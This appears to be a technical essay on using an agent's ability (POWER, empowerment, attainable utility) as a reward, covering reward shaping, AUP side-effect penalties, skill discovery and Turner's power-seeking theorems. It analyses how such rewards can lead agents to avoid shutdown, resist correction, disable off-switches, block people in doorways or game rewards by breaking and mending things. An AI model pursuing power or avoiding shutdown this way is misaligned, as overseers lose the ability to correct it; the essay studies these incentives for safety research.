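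As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence this term because it depends only on the starting state. Some steps in a loop can still have a positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping. By the theorem's converse, no other form of extra reward that depends only on the transition is safe under all possible environment dynamics.

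When ability is the shaping potential, a robot whose best route led through a vase will therefore still go through it. A robot with no task reward has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Shaping doesn't protect anything. It also adds no incentive to gain power, though the task itself may create one.

Suppose the robot's ability is 0.75 and drops to zero when someone switches it off. If it accepts shutdown now, it loses 0.75 in shaping reward. If it keeps running, it loses $0.75 - 0.99 \times 0.75 = 0.0075$ at every step, which also adds up to 0.75 with discounting. The shaping reward therefore gives it no reason to prefer either option. It would gain 0.75 by staying on if it were rewarded for the plain difference in ability, and 75 if it were rewarded for the level.

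When an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the agent's total, so the agent can raise that total by choosing where to finish. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), Grześ found in 2017 that this can change the optimal policy, and proposed setting the potential of every terminal state to zero to prevent it.

For a designer worried about side effects, leaving the terminal potential above zero is more useful than setting it to zero. Suppose the parcel robot again chooses between three steps through the vase and five steps round it, and delivery ends the episode. If its ability at the door counts, the direct route adds $0.99^3 \times 0.50 = 0.49$ to the total and the detour adds $0.99^5 \times 0.75 = 0.71$. The difference of 0.23 far exceeds the 0.02 that the robot loses by delivering later, so it goes round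 the vase, whereas it would smash the vase if the terminal potential were zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* also leaves terminal potentials above zero, but does so to speed up learning, because in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, setting them to zero would give all episodes that miss the goal the same return.

The theorem is about optimal policies and doesn't describe how an agent behaves while it learns. In the simplest kind of Q-learning, which keeps a table of values, Wiewiora showed that shaping has the same effect as starting every Q-value in a state at $\Phi(s)$. An agent with ability as its potential would therefore start out expecting more reward from states where it can do more. With deep networks, Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory it should make no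 difference.

An agent usually has to learn its estimate of its own ability, so $\Phi$ changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the sum still telescopes if each step uses the estimate the agent had when it left $s$ and the one it had when it reached $s'$. Bahrpeyma warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters, as an estimate based on learned skills would, the guarantee applies to the environment and the learner together, not to the environment alone.

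### Leaving out the discount

The plain difference, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, looks like a harmless simplification of shaping, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the two formulas barely differ on any one step. But the plain difference equals the shaping reward plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, and that remainder is a small income for the level of ability. Over an endless run the total is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

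In the table, each entry for the plain difference is one hundredth of the entry for the level, minus 0.75. Without a task, the two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies. With a task, the optimal policies can differ greatly, because the plain difference gives ability a hundredth of the weight. If ability lies between 0 and 1, the total reward from the plain difference can never differ by more than 1 point between two policies. Under this reward the robot will deliver its parcel, since the 1 point for delivery exceeds the 0.75 it loses when the episode ends and its ability drops to zero.

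Krakovna and colleagues derive nearly the same reward differently. They reward the agent for its ability to complete a future task, with a weight of $1-\gamma$ at ordinary steps and 1 at the end of the episode. They interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the current task stops at any given step. Over an episode, these rewards add up to $\Phi(s_0)$ plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the plain differences. They don't state this equivalence, but it follows from writing out both sums. Their reward therefore includes a term for the state in which the agent leaves the world, which a terminal potential of zero would remove.

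### Breaking and mending

All the signed rewards so far subtract as much for a loss as they add for the matching gain, apart from discounting. A reward for gains alone subtracts nothing for losses. The robot then gets nothing for keeping the vase whole and 0.25 each time it mends the vase, so the best policy in the table is to break and mend the vase for ever, for a total of 12.4.

The strength of this incentive depends on the horizon of $\Phi$. Attainable utility has a long horizon, so it includes any repairs the agent could make. If the robot can mend the vase in one step, breaking it only delays the benefit of a whole vase by one step, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ ability falls by 0.0025 instead of 0.25. Breaking and mending the vase forever is then worth 0.12. If repairs take longer, each cycle earns more reward but cycles are less frequent, and the total stays below 0.25. A long horizon therefore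 removes most of the incentive, but not all of it, because leaving the vase alone still earns nothing. A measure with a short horizon, such as empowerment over a few steps, can count a repairable loss as a complete one.

### Rescue at every step

Rewarding improvement over a no-op seems fairer, since the agent gets no credit for what would have happened anyway. At the conveyor belt, a no-op would reduce the robot's ability by 0.25, so pushing the vase back earns a reward of 0.25. The same danger and reward recur at the next step, so pushing forever earns $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$. Putting the vase on the table earns 0.25 only once, because a no-op would no longer reduce the robot's ability after that. The robot's ability stays at 0.75 in both cases, yet it earns a hundred times as much by keeping the vase in danger.

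A far-sighted measure doesn't remove this incentive. If the robot can mend the vase in one step, pushing for ever earns only 0.25, but using the table then earns only 0.0025. If a broken vase stays broken, the rewards don't shrink. An example that Krakovna and colleagues use against stepwise penalties shows how an agent could even create the danger itself. The agent opens a door to go out, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door barely reduces the agent's ability, because the agent could still close it. If nobody can mend the vase, closing the door then earns the full 0.25, because a no-op would have let the vase break. If the agent can repeat this, opening and closing the door every two steps is worth about 12.4, and the vase never breaks.

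Longer comparisons, such as the nine-step ones of Turner and colleagues' planning agents, remove this incentive. One push then earns nothing, because the vase falls anyway once the pushing stops, while putting it on the table still earns 0.25. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* takes a discounted average over the whole future of doing nothing instead:

$$\bar\Phi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s^{(k)})$$

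Here $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s$. A push now delays the fall by one step, so it earns 0.0025. Pushing for ever earns 0.25, the same as using the table.

The two totals match for a general reason, which no paper gives. The definition implies that $\bar\Phi(s)$ equals $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$ plus $\gamma\bar\Phi(s_\varnothing)$. If the agent receives $\bar\Phi(s') - \bar\Phi(s_\varnothing)$ for each step, substituting for $\bar\Phi(s_\varnothing)$ makes most of the sum telescope, and the total becomes

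$$-\frac{\bar\Phi(s_0)}{\gamma} + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)$$

The first term is a constant, and the second is an ongoing reward for the level of ability, scaled down. So a designer who fixes this reward by looking far enough ahead ends up with the level reward again, including its incentive to gain ability and keep it.

### AUP's baselines with the sign reversed

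AUP involves the same choice of baseline. Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world suited to the correct goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world began suited to that goal, and the inaction baseline assumes that natural processes will make it so. AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which restarts from the current state at each step, to allow for people and other processes that keep responding to the agent.

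A signed reward cannot express the first two of these assumptions. The agent can't alter the starting state, or what would have happened had it never acted, so subtracting the value of either from $\Phi(s')$ takes the same amount from every policy. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the level reward, unless the agent can change how long the episode lasts. The absolute value in AUP prevents this cancellation, which is why the baseline matters so much there. The entries for the signed reward below are derivations that assume the sushi adds to what the agent can do.

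| Baseline | Main fault under AUP | Signed reward with the same baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Resists natural change, so takes the sushi off the belt | Takes the sushi off the belt |
| Inaction from the start | Rescues a vase, then puts it back in danger | Keeps the vase safe, but takes the sushi off the belt |
| Stepwise, one step ahead | Misses delayed damage | Takes the sushi off the belt, and prefers places that need constant rescue |

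The only fault that AUP fully shares with the reward for ability is that it can make the agent interfere with events around it when the baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper tested this in a gridworld where a hungry person waits for sushi at the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone. With a starting-state baseline, both the reachability penalty and the attainable utility penalty made it take the sushi. The reasons for interfering differ slightly between AUP and the reward for ability, because AUP with this baseline also penalises gains in ability that the agent didn't cause. If a visitor unlocked a door, an AUP agent would have reason to lock it again, while an agent with the signed reward would leave it open.

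With the inaction baseline, the two objectives lead to opposite behaviour. In the Offset gridworld, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so AUP penalises the agent at every step the vase stays whole, and the agent puts it back after collecting its reward. Reversing the sign rewards the agent at each of those steps instead, so it has no reason to put the vase back. For the same reason, it rescues the sushi, which AUP with this baseline leaves alone.

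The stepwise baseline works badly where doing nothing is disastrous. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it too. AUP's absolute value would even penalise it for keeping the coffee in the cup. The signed reward does give the agent a reason not to spill the coffee, since both outcomes score higher than a crash and keeping the coffee scores highest. But if the agent compares only one step ahead, it gets a reward for every bend it survives and none once it has parked, so it has a reason to keep driving.

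## Ability that lies in the world and ability that lies in the agent

So far, ability has depended only on the agent's state, so the parcel robot could become more able only by going somewhere better or changing something around it. An agent can also become more able by learning. Suppose a robot is in front of a locked cupboard. It may need to fetch the key, or it may already hold the key and need to learn how to turn it. Holding the key is an ability that lies in the world, since any robot in that position would have it. Knowing how to turn the key lies in the agent, which keeps the skill when it moves to another cupboard. Some repertoire rewards mostly encourage the agent to reach better positions and others mostly encourage it to learn, while AUP penalises only changes of position.

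### What the agent knows how to do

POWER uses optimal values, which assume that the agent already knows the best policy for every goal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues drop this assumption. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, they point out, yet it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. They introduce a function called pol, which takes a goal and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows for that goal. For a discount rate below 1, suboptimal POWER is

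$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma) \right]$$

where $s'$ is the state after the first action that pol recommends in $s$. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Their example has a start state, a left state, a right state and five end states that the agent can never leave. The agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. At the start, half lead to the left state and half to the right state. From the left state, half the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. From the right state, one action leads to end state 3, another leads to end state 4, and all the others lead to end state 5. An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn how to reach every state except end states 3 and 4.

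Turner and colleagues give the agent's ability at the start for three stages of knowledge. Under pol 1, it is the mean of one draw from the reward distribution; under pol 2, the expected maximum of three draws; and under pol 3, the expected maximum of five. The table assumes rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discount rate tends to 1. The last two columns follow from the same definition.

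| What the agent knows | At the start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| pol 1: nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pol 2: all but the way to end states 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| pol 3: everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The agent's ability at the start rises from 0.50 to 0.83 without any change in the world. Learning also changes which position is better. The agent can do more from the left state with pol 2, but more from the right state with pol 3.

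A gain in ability therefore doesn't always divide neatly between position and learning. An agent in the right state with pol 3 has 0.08 more ability than one in the left state with pol 2. If we change the position first, the move lowers ability by 0.17 and learning then adds 0.25. If we change the knowledge first, learning adds nothing and the move adds 0.08. The attribution is clear only when either position or knowledge stays fixed.

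Learning cannot raise an agent's suboptimal POWER above the ordinary POWER of its state. An agent whose reward is its suboptimal POWER can at first increase that reward by practising, but once it knows the best policy for every goal, it can do so only by changing its position or its surroundings.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery works mostly on the agent's side. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN that needs no task reward. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill $z$ at random from a fixed list, and the agent follows that skill until the episode ends. A classifier looks at the states the agent visits and guesses which skill it is following. The agent's reward at each step is

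$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With eight equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the agent earns 3 bits when the classifier is certain and correct, nothing when the classifier can only guess, and −1 when it gives the correct skill a probability of just 1/16. The classifier and the agent train together, one to recognise skills and the other to make them recognisable.

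DIAYN's classifier is given states and not actions, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. If a robot arm grips a cup without moving it, an observer can't tell how hard it is gripping. DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. With that randomness, the classifier would confuse two skills that differ only slightly, so the skills have to visit clearly different states.

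In simulation, a two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The agent is rewarded as much for falling over as for running if the classifier can recognise it. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but not to walk in a straight line.

DIAYN can also give an agent a reason to improve its position. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway but spread out in the room, where the classifier could tell them apart. This incentive is limited because $q$ is at most 1, so with eight skills no step can earn more than $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A robot that already goes to eight distinct corners of a room has almost nothing to gain from unlocking the next room, apart from the bonus for randomness.

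METRA, a later method, doesn't have this ceiling. Each skill is a direction in the agent's learned representation of the state, and the agent earns reward when its state moves in that direction, so it has a reason to keep going. Ji and colleagues report in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that earlier work found this way of representing skills important for behaviour that continues and fills the available space. Such a reward could encourage an agent to open the next door, since that would let it travel further.

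### Rewards for learning

Other methods look directly at whether the agent is improving. Learning progress is the change in an agent's performance on a goal over a period of training. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) defines a version of it as

$$\text{LP}(g;\tau) = \left| d(g;\pi_\tau) - d(g;\pi_{\tau-\Delta\tau}) \right|$$

where $d$ is performance on goal $g$, $\pi_\tau$ is the policy after training for time $\tau$, and $\Delta\tau$ is the length of the period. Most methods measure how well the agent does straight away, while this version measures performance after the agent has had a chance to adapt to the goal.

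Learning progress on a goal stops when the agent's success rate stops changing. If the rate rises from 0 to 0.8 and stays there, the total progress is 0.8. Because the measure takes the absolute value of each change, it also counts deterioration, so forgetting the goal and learning it again would add another 1.6. This is harmless when a program uses learning progress to choose which goals to practise, because the agent returns to goals it is getting worse at. But if the same formula were used to reward an agent that controlled its own training, the agent could increase its reward by forgetting goals.

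Researchers have used the idea since the 1990s. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes many methods that reward an agent for errors in its predictions or for progress in learning, and others in which agents generate and practise their own goals. It notes that in all of them, a signal that somebody engineered still defines what counts as development. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), language-model agents use predictions of their learning progress to choose among many goals.

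Much recent work on language models rewards learnability instead. One model or role, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts each one several times. The proposer's reward depends on $p$, the share of attempts that succeed. In *ANCORA* (2026), one version of this reward is $4p(1-p)$, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. *More* (2026) uses $1-p$ for valid tasks that the solver solves at least once in eight attempts, and zero for all others.

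| Successes in eight attempts | ANCORA, $4p(1-p)$ | More, $1-p$ if $p>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas reward a task's difficulty at one moment, whether or not the solver is improving. A task to predict a coin toss would always have a success rate of about one half and earn the full ANCORA reward, although the solver would learn nothing. Designers have to exclude such tasks by other means. More accepts only tasks whose programs always give the same result. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) also sets the highest reward for difficulty at a success rate of one half. It has the proposer carry out its own task in the environment and compares the states the solver reaches with those the proposer reached.

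As the solver improves, the proposer stops earning reward for old tasks. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the proposer's reward rose and then gradually fell to a stable positive level, while the solver's rose and stayed high. The paper attributes the fall to questions becoming easier for the solver, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) avoids the computation needed for repeated attempts by estimating the success rate from a model's internal activations. In coding, this roughly doubled the share of generated tasks at a useful difficulty. The solver stayed fixed in those experiments, but the paper acknowledges that in practice a task's usefulness depends on what the solver has already mastered.

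These rewards keep the solver learning as long as the proposer can find tasks that are slightly too hard for it. But the agent earns nothing extra for being in a position from which it could do more, and what it learns ends up in the network's weights.

### Potential and effective empowerment

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for empowerment. Potential empowerment measures how much control a state makes possible, and effective empowerment measures how much control a given set of skills exercises from that state. For example, a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there could go down by any of several trails, but doesn't use that control until setting off down one of them.

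For a set of skills $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$, the two quantities are

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^\pi(Z; S_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_\pi\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

$Z$ is a randomly drawn skill, and $S_+$ is the agent's state at a random stopping time. The process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so a higher discount rate $\gamma$ means a longer horizon. The two measures are related much as ordinary POWER and suboptimal POWER are, since one uses the best possible behaviour and the other uses the agent's actual behaviour.

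Ji and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on a simulated hill that was easier to descend than to climb. The agent rewarded for potential empowerment went to the top, while the agent rewarded for effective empowerment learned a different way down for each skill. In a gridworld where a key gave access to extra areas, the potential-empowerment agent fetched the key before going to the middle of the room. In another gridworld, which had two rooms with a door between them, the doorway had the most potential empowerment when the discount rate was 0.95. An agent rewarded only for potential empowerment would therefore have an incentive to stand in the doorway, where it could block other people.

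DIAYN and METRA belong with effective empowerment because they train a set of skills, usually from a fixed start, and have no separate policy that looks for better starting points. *Scaling Empowered Agents* adds a policy that seeks out states with high estimated potential empowerment. The estimate comes from the skills, since a state from which the classifier can identify many skills must have at least that much potential empowerment. Each training episode begins with this policy and then switches to one of the skills.

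The estimate is limited by the agent's skills. Like the agent with pol 2, such an agent may avoid a state that would let it do more, because it hasn't yet learned how to use that state. It also practises its skills starting from wherever the second policy takes it, which could raise the estimate there and lead the agent to return. A high reward may therefore mean that the agent has found a better position, learned more, or both.

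For language-model agents, it may be unclear what belongs to the agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures effective empowerment as an average over the states an agent encounters. The policy in its definition includes the model and the prompt, which can contain memories. If an agent writes useful notes to a file and reads them later, a designer can count the notes either as something the agent has learned or as a tool it has acquired.

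### When bits and goals disagree

Even for an agent that knows everything, potential empowerment and POWER can rank positions differently. Suppose the agent can choose any of $k$ outcomes and keep it forever. With uniform rewards, as in the shutdown calculation, its POWER tends to $k/(k+1)$, while its empowerment is $\log_2 k$.

| Reachable outcomes, $k$ | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
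| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 |

Doubling the number of outcomes, $k$, always adds one bit to empowerment, but it adds 0.13 to POWER at $k=2$ and only 0.0005 at $k=1{,}024$. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has the same incentive to double its options however many it has, while an agent rewarded for this form of POWER soon has little to gain from doing so.

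However, the ceiling on POWER comes from the goal distribution. If rewards followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, where very high values are rare but possible, the expected maximum of $k$ draws would be $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. This grows like the natural logarithm of $k$, as empowerment does. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, so a ceiling always exists, but a distribution with a few very high rewards can place it far above the POWER an agent can reach.

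They also found cases in which they consider empowerment misleading. In one, empowerment over $n$ steps keeps changing between even and odd $n$, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control along the way. In a simplified version of this second case, an agent passes through one of two rooms and then settles in one of two others. It has two possible routes if its choice of the first room fixes the second, and four if it can choose each room freely. Either way, it can reach two rooms after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is one bit at both horizons. But the agent can fully achieve a goal that rewards the left room of the first pair and then the right room of the second only if it can choose each room freely.

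The random clock in *The Geometry of Empowerment* averages over stopping times, which removes the problem with even and odd horizons. It doesn't help with the rooms, because the clock stops only once and reveals either the first room or the second, so the agent still conveys one bit. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring information about the agent's whole path instead.

Unreliable control can also make empowerment and POWER disagree. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety in the outcomes an agent can bring about and control over which one occurs. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a state with two reliable outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, although the second state is better for achieving goals. Suppose an agent aiming at one of three outcomes gets it 85% of the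 time and otherwise gets either of the others with equal probability. Its empowerment is 0.83 bits and its POWER is 0.69. With two perfectly reliable outcomes, its empowerment would be 1 bit and its POWER 0.67.

Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment guarantees some ability to achieve goals. In a world with finitely many states and goals that favour none of them, the average return of the best skill for each goal is at least about half the effective empowerment, measured in natural units of information. This lower bound doesn't rank states, as the example with three outcomes shows, and it becomes less informative as the number of skills grows. With continuous states, it can fail. An agent that could turn a pen to a million distinguishable angles would have about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly any ordinary goal depends on a pen's angle. The guarantee also fails when goals concern only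 things the agent can't control.

### Goals announced early and goals announced late

Many researchers train agents on large collections of goals, which resembles rewarding them for the range of things they can do. Whether this gives an agent a reason to keep its options open depends on when it learns its goal. If the robot is told at the start of each episode to deliver a parcel, it gains nothing by keeping the vase whole for other episodes. Training on many goals then improves its policies, but each policy can still destroy whatever its own goal doesn't need.

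Things change if the goal comes later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* models this as a game in which an agent acts for a while before a person tells it the true goal. Let $t$ be the step at which the message arrives and $\bar{R}(s)$ the reward of state $s$ averaged over all the goals the person might have. Turner proves in Theorem 3.7 that the agent's expected return, scaled by $1-\gamma$, is

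$$(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i\, \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right]$$

The agent should therefore trade average reward during the wait against POWER at the moment it learns the goal.

Suppose the parcel robot can wait in a dead end or at a junction, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The dead end has an average reward of 0.6 per step, and the robot can never leave it, so its POWER is also 0.6. The junction has an average reward of 0.5 and POWER of 0.9, since it leads to nine places. If the goal arrives at step 10, waiting at the junction is worth 0.86 and waiting in the dead end is worth 0.60. If the goal arrives at step 500, waiting at the junction is worth only 0.50. The dead end is better if the goal arrives after more than about 137 steps. If all states have the same average reward, the choice depends only on POWER.

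The theorem has strict conditions. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent observes it fully. Each possible goal assigns a bounded reward to every state. The person can affect the environment only by sending the message, which contains the complete reward function. The agent has no other way to learn about the goal, and once it has the message, it follows an optimal policy. Most importantly, nothing the agent does affects when the person sends the message.

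If the message has a fixed probability $p$ of arriving at each step, the best behaviour before it arrives is the optimal policy for the reward

$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

with a discount rate of $(1-p)\gamma$. This is an average task reward plus an income for the level of ability. At $p = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the two have roughly equal weight, because an optimal value can be up to 100 times the reward of a single step.

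Turner also rewrites this reward to look like AUP, by subtracting the ability the agent would have had if it had done nothing from the start. The weight on the difference is $p/(1-p)$. The thesis says this weight goes to infinity as $p$ falls to zero, but it goes to zero. A limit of zero fits the theorem, since an agent that will almost certainly never hear the goal has little reason to prepare for it.

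Unlike AUP, the rewritten version has no absolute value. It rewards gains in ability, so the delayed-goal game justifies a repertoire reward better than it justifies AUP. The thesis says that it has not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game. It adds that an agent which maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach. Neither can happen within the game, where an agent could disable its off-switch, lock the door and still receive the person's message on time.

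Turner tested AUP by this standard in Options and Damage, two of the gridworlds from the 2019 experiments, revealing the true goal at step 10. In Options, the AUP agent did better than one trained only on the task reward for 78% of 1,000 randomly generated goals. In Damage, it did better for 49%, with a median difference close to zero. Turner didn't know why the results differed. Neither gridworld has an off-switch, so the tests can't show how an agent would behave if it could avoid being corrected.

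### What AUP opposes

AUP's penalty compares an action with doing nothing, using the same Q-functions for both. When the agent learns a better way to pursue an auxiliary goal, both estimates can rise, and an equal rise cancels out. AUP therefore has no general penalty for becoming more skilled. It counteracts rewards for moving to a state with more options.

| Objective | What it encourages | How AUP relates to it |
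|---|---|---|
| Income from POWER or potential empowerment | A better position | Penalises the gains it rewards |
| DIAYN and METRA | Recognisable skills, and sometimes room to use them | Penalises only what the skills change in the world |
| Learning progress and learnability | Practice on goals that are neither mastered nor hopeless | No direct conflict |
| Many goals, each announced at the start | Success at the announced goal | Penalises ability lost or gained on the way |
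| A goal announced later | Average reward and a good position | Agrees on losses, opposes gains |

Learning still affects the penalty, because AUP can count only the abilities that the agent's Q-functions reflect. In the example with five end states, suppose that doing nothing would leave the agent in end state 5 for good, while some action would take it to the right state. With pol 2, the agent expects to finish in end state 5 either way, so the penalty is zero. With pol 3, it can choose among three end states after the action, and the average penalty is 0.25, even though the action and its effect on the world are the same. An AUP agent that hasn't yet learned what a position is good for may therefore move there without penalty and discover its advantages afterwards.

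Whether AUP penalises a language model for writing notes to a file would depend on how the designer classifies the file. AUP penalises the writing if the file is part of the state and the Q-functions reflect its usefulness, but does not if the file counts as part of the agent's policy.

Most skill discovery takes place in simulators that reset after every episode. A reset removes any tools or territory the agent has acquired, so the agent carries only what it has learned into the next episode. This makes the training less of a concern than continually rewarding an agent for ability in a world that doesn't reset, but it doesn't make the resulting skills safe. Since the simulator replaces every broken vase, the agent has no reason to learn skills that leave vases intact for later. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest choosing the skill that gets the most reward on a new task and training it further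 with that reward. From then on, the task reward determines whether the agent has a reason to seek power, and the earlier practice may make it better at doing so.

Without resets, skill discovery looks more like the other repertoire rewards. The agent would start each episode where the previous one ended, and a door it had opened would stay open. But DIAYN's agent maximises its reward within one episode, so it would have no reason to leave the world usable for the next skill. Turner's thesis mentions an approach that trains an agent to stay able to return to its starting state, but notes that this is often impossible because some changes can't be undone.

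## What the power-seeking theorems say when ability is itself the reward

Turner and colleagues showed that most goals favour power-seeking in certain environments. They also proved results about how POWER varies between states, which hold whatever the agent's goal is. If an agent's reward is POWER, these results describe how its reward varies. The propositions in this section are theirs, but they do not use POWER as a reward. The conclusions about an agent rewarded for POWER, and most of the worked figures, are inferences from their definitions.

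### Orbits, and what counts as most goals

The usual result is easiest to see in Turner and colleagues' running example, an environment with eight states. The agent begins in a start state with three exits and can't return to it. The left exit leads through an entrance to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 for good, but from L2 it must go straight back to L1. The right exit leads through another entrance to rooms R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either room or move between them. The third exit leads to a terminal state representing shutdown.

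With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, POWER is 1/2 in the shutdown state, 0.58 in L1 and 2/3 in R1. Other goal distributions give other rankings, so a general theorem about power-seeking can't rely on this distribution. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each goal with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all goals made by rearranging the same rewards among the states.

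A goal that gives 1 point per step in two of the eight states and nothing elsewhere has an orbit of 28 members, one for each pair of states. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can get more in the right-hand rooms for 11 of these members, more in the left-hand rooms for 9, and the same in both for 8.

In every orbit, at least as many goals favour the right-hand rooms as the left-hand ones. If we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, every goal that favoured the left turns into one that favours the right, and no two goals turn into the same one. Each of the two extra goals that favour the right rewards L2 and one of the right-hand rooms. Under these goals, the agent can collect a point at every step on the right, but only at every other step on the left.

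Goal distributions have orbits too, which consist of all the ways to permute the states in every goal at once. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the goal distribution, such as the POWER of R1 and the POWER of L1. Then $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ for most distributions if, in the orbit of every distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \;\geq\; \big|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|$$

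where $\mathcal{D}'$ runs over the orbit. This is a weaker condition than the word "most" suggests, because a draw satisfies it. If a goal rewards only one of the eight states, the left-hand rooms are better for two members of the orbit and the right-hand rooms for two.

The advantage of the right-hand rooms comes from their options. Turner and colleagues define an option as a visit distribution, which records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. The agent has two options from L1, staying there or alternating between L1 and L2. It has three from R1, staying there, alternating between R1 and R2, or moving to R2 and staying there. The swap turns both left-hand options into right-hand ones and leaves one right-hand option unmatched. In their terms, the options at R1 contain a copy of those at L1.

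Part 2 of Proposition 6.9 applies this to an agent's choice of action. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of those after another, and the agent can reach each set of options only by taking the corresponding action. Then, for most goal distributions, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal, at any discount rate. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, going right is optimal for 47% of goals, going left for 29% and shutdown for 24%.

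Exact copies are rare in larger environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove results for agents that maximise average reward. For those agents, only the states or cycles in which they can settle matter. They tend not to settle in any one state if they could settle in several others, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state. In the game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while escaping leaves thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to escape, although few of them resemble the game's score.

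These results concern proportions of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds lower bounds on the proportions, which rise as more power is at stake, and extends the results to many kinds of agent that do not act optimally. The agent still accepts shutdown under some goals, and a designer might find one of them.

### Putting POWER in the place of the reward

Now let the agent's reward in each state be the POWER of that state:

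$$R_P(s) = \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma)$$

$R_P$ is a reward function like any other, so it has an orbit, and the results about optimal actions apply to that orbit. They don't establish whether $R_P$ itself is in the majority.

$R_P$ can fall in the minority of its orbit. Suppose an agent is at a junction with nine exits, each leading to a different terminal state, and it can also wait at the junction indefinitely. With independent uniform rewards, the junction has a POWER of 10/11, or 0.91, and each terminal state has a POWER of 0.50. The orbit of $R_P$ has ten members, one for each state that could receive the high reward. Under nine of them the agent should leave by one of the exits, and under the tenth, which is $R_P$ itself, it should stay.

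We therefore can't predict what an agent rewarded for POWER will do from the fact that most goals favour an action. The propositions about POWER itself are more useful, because they describe how much reward the agent gets in each state.

| Proposition | Condition | Consequence when POWER is the reward |
|---|---|---|
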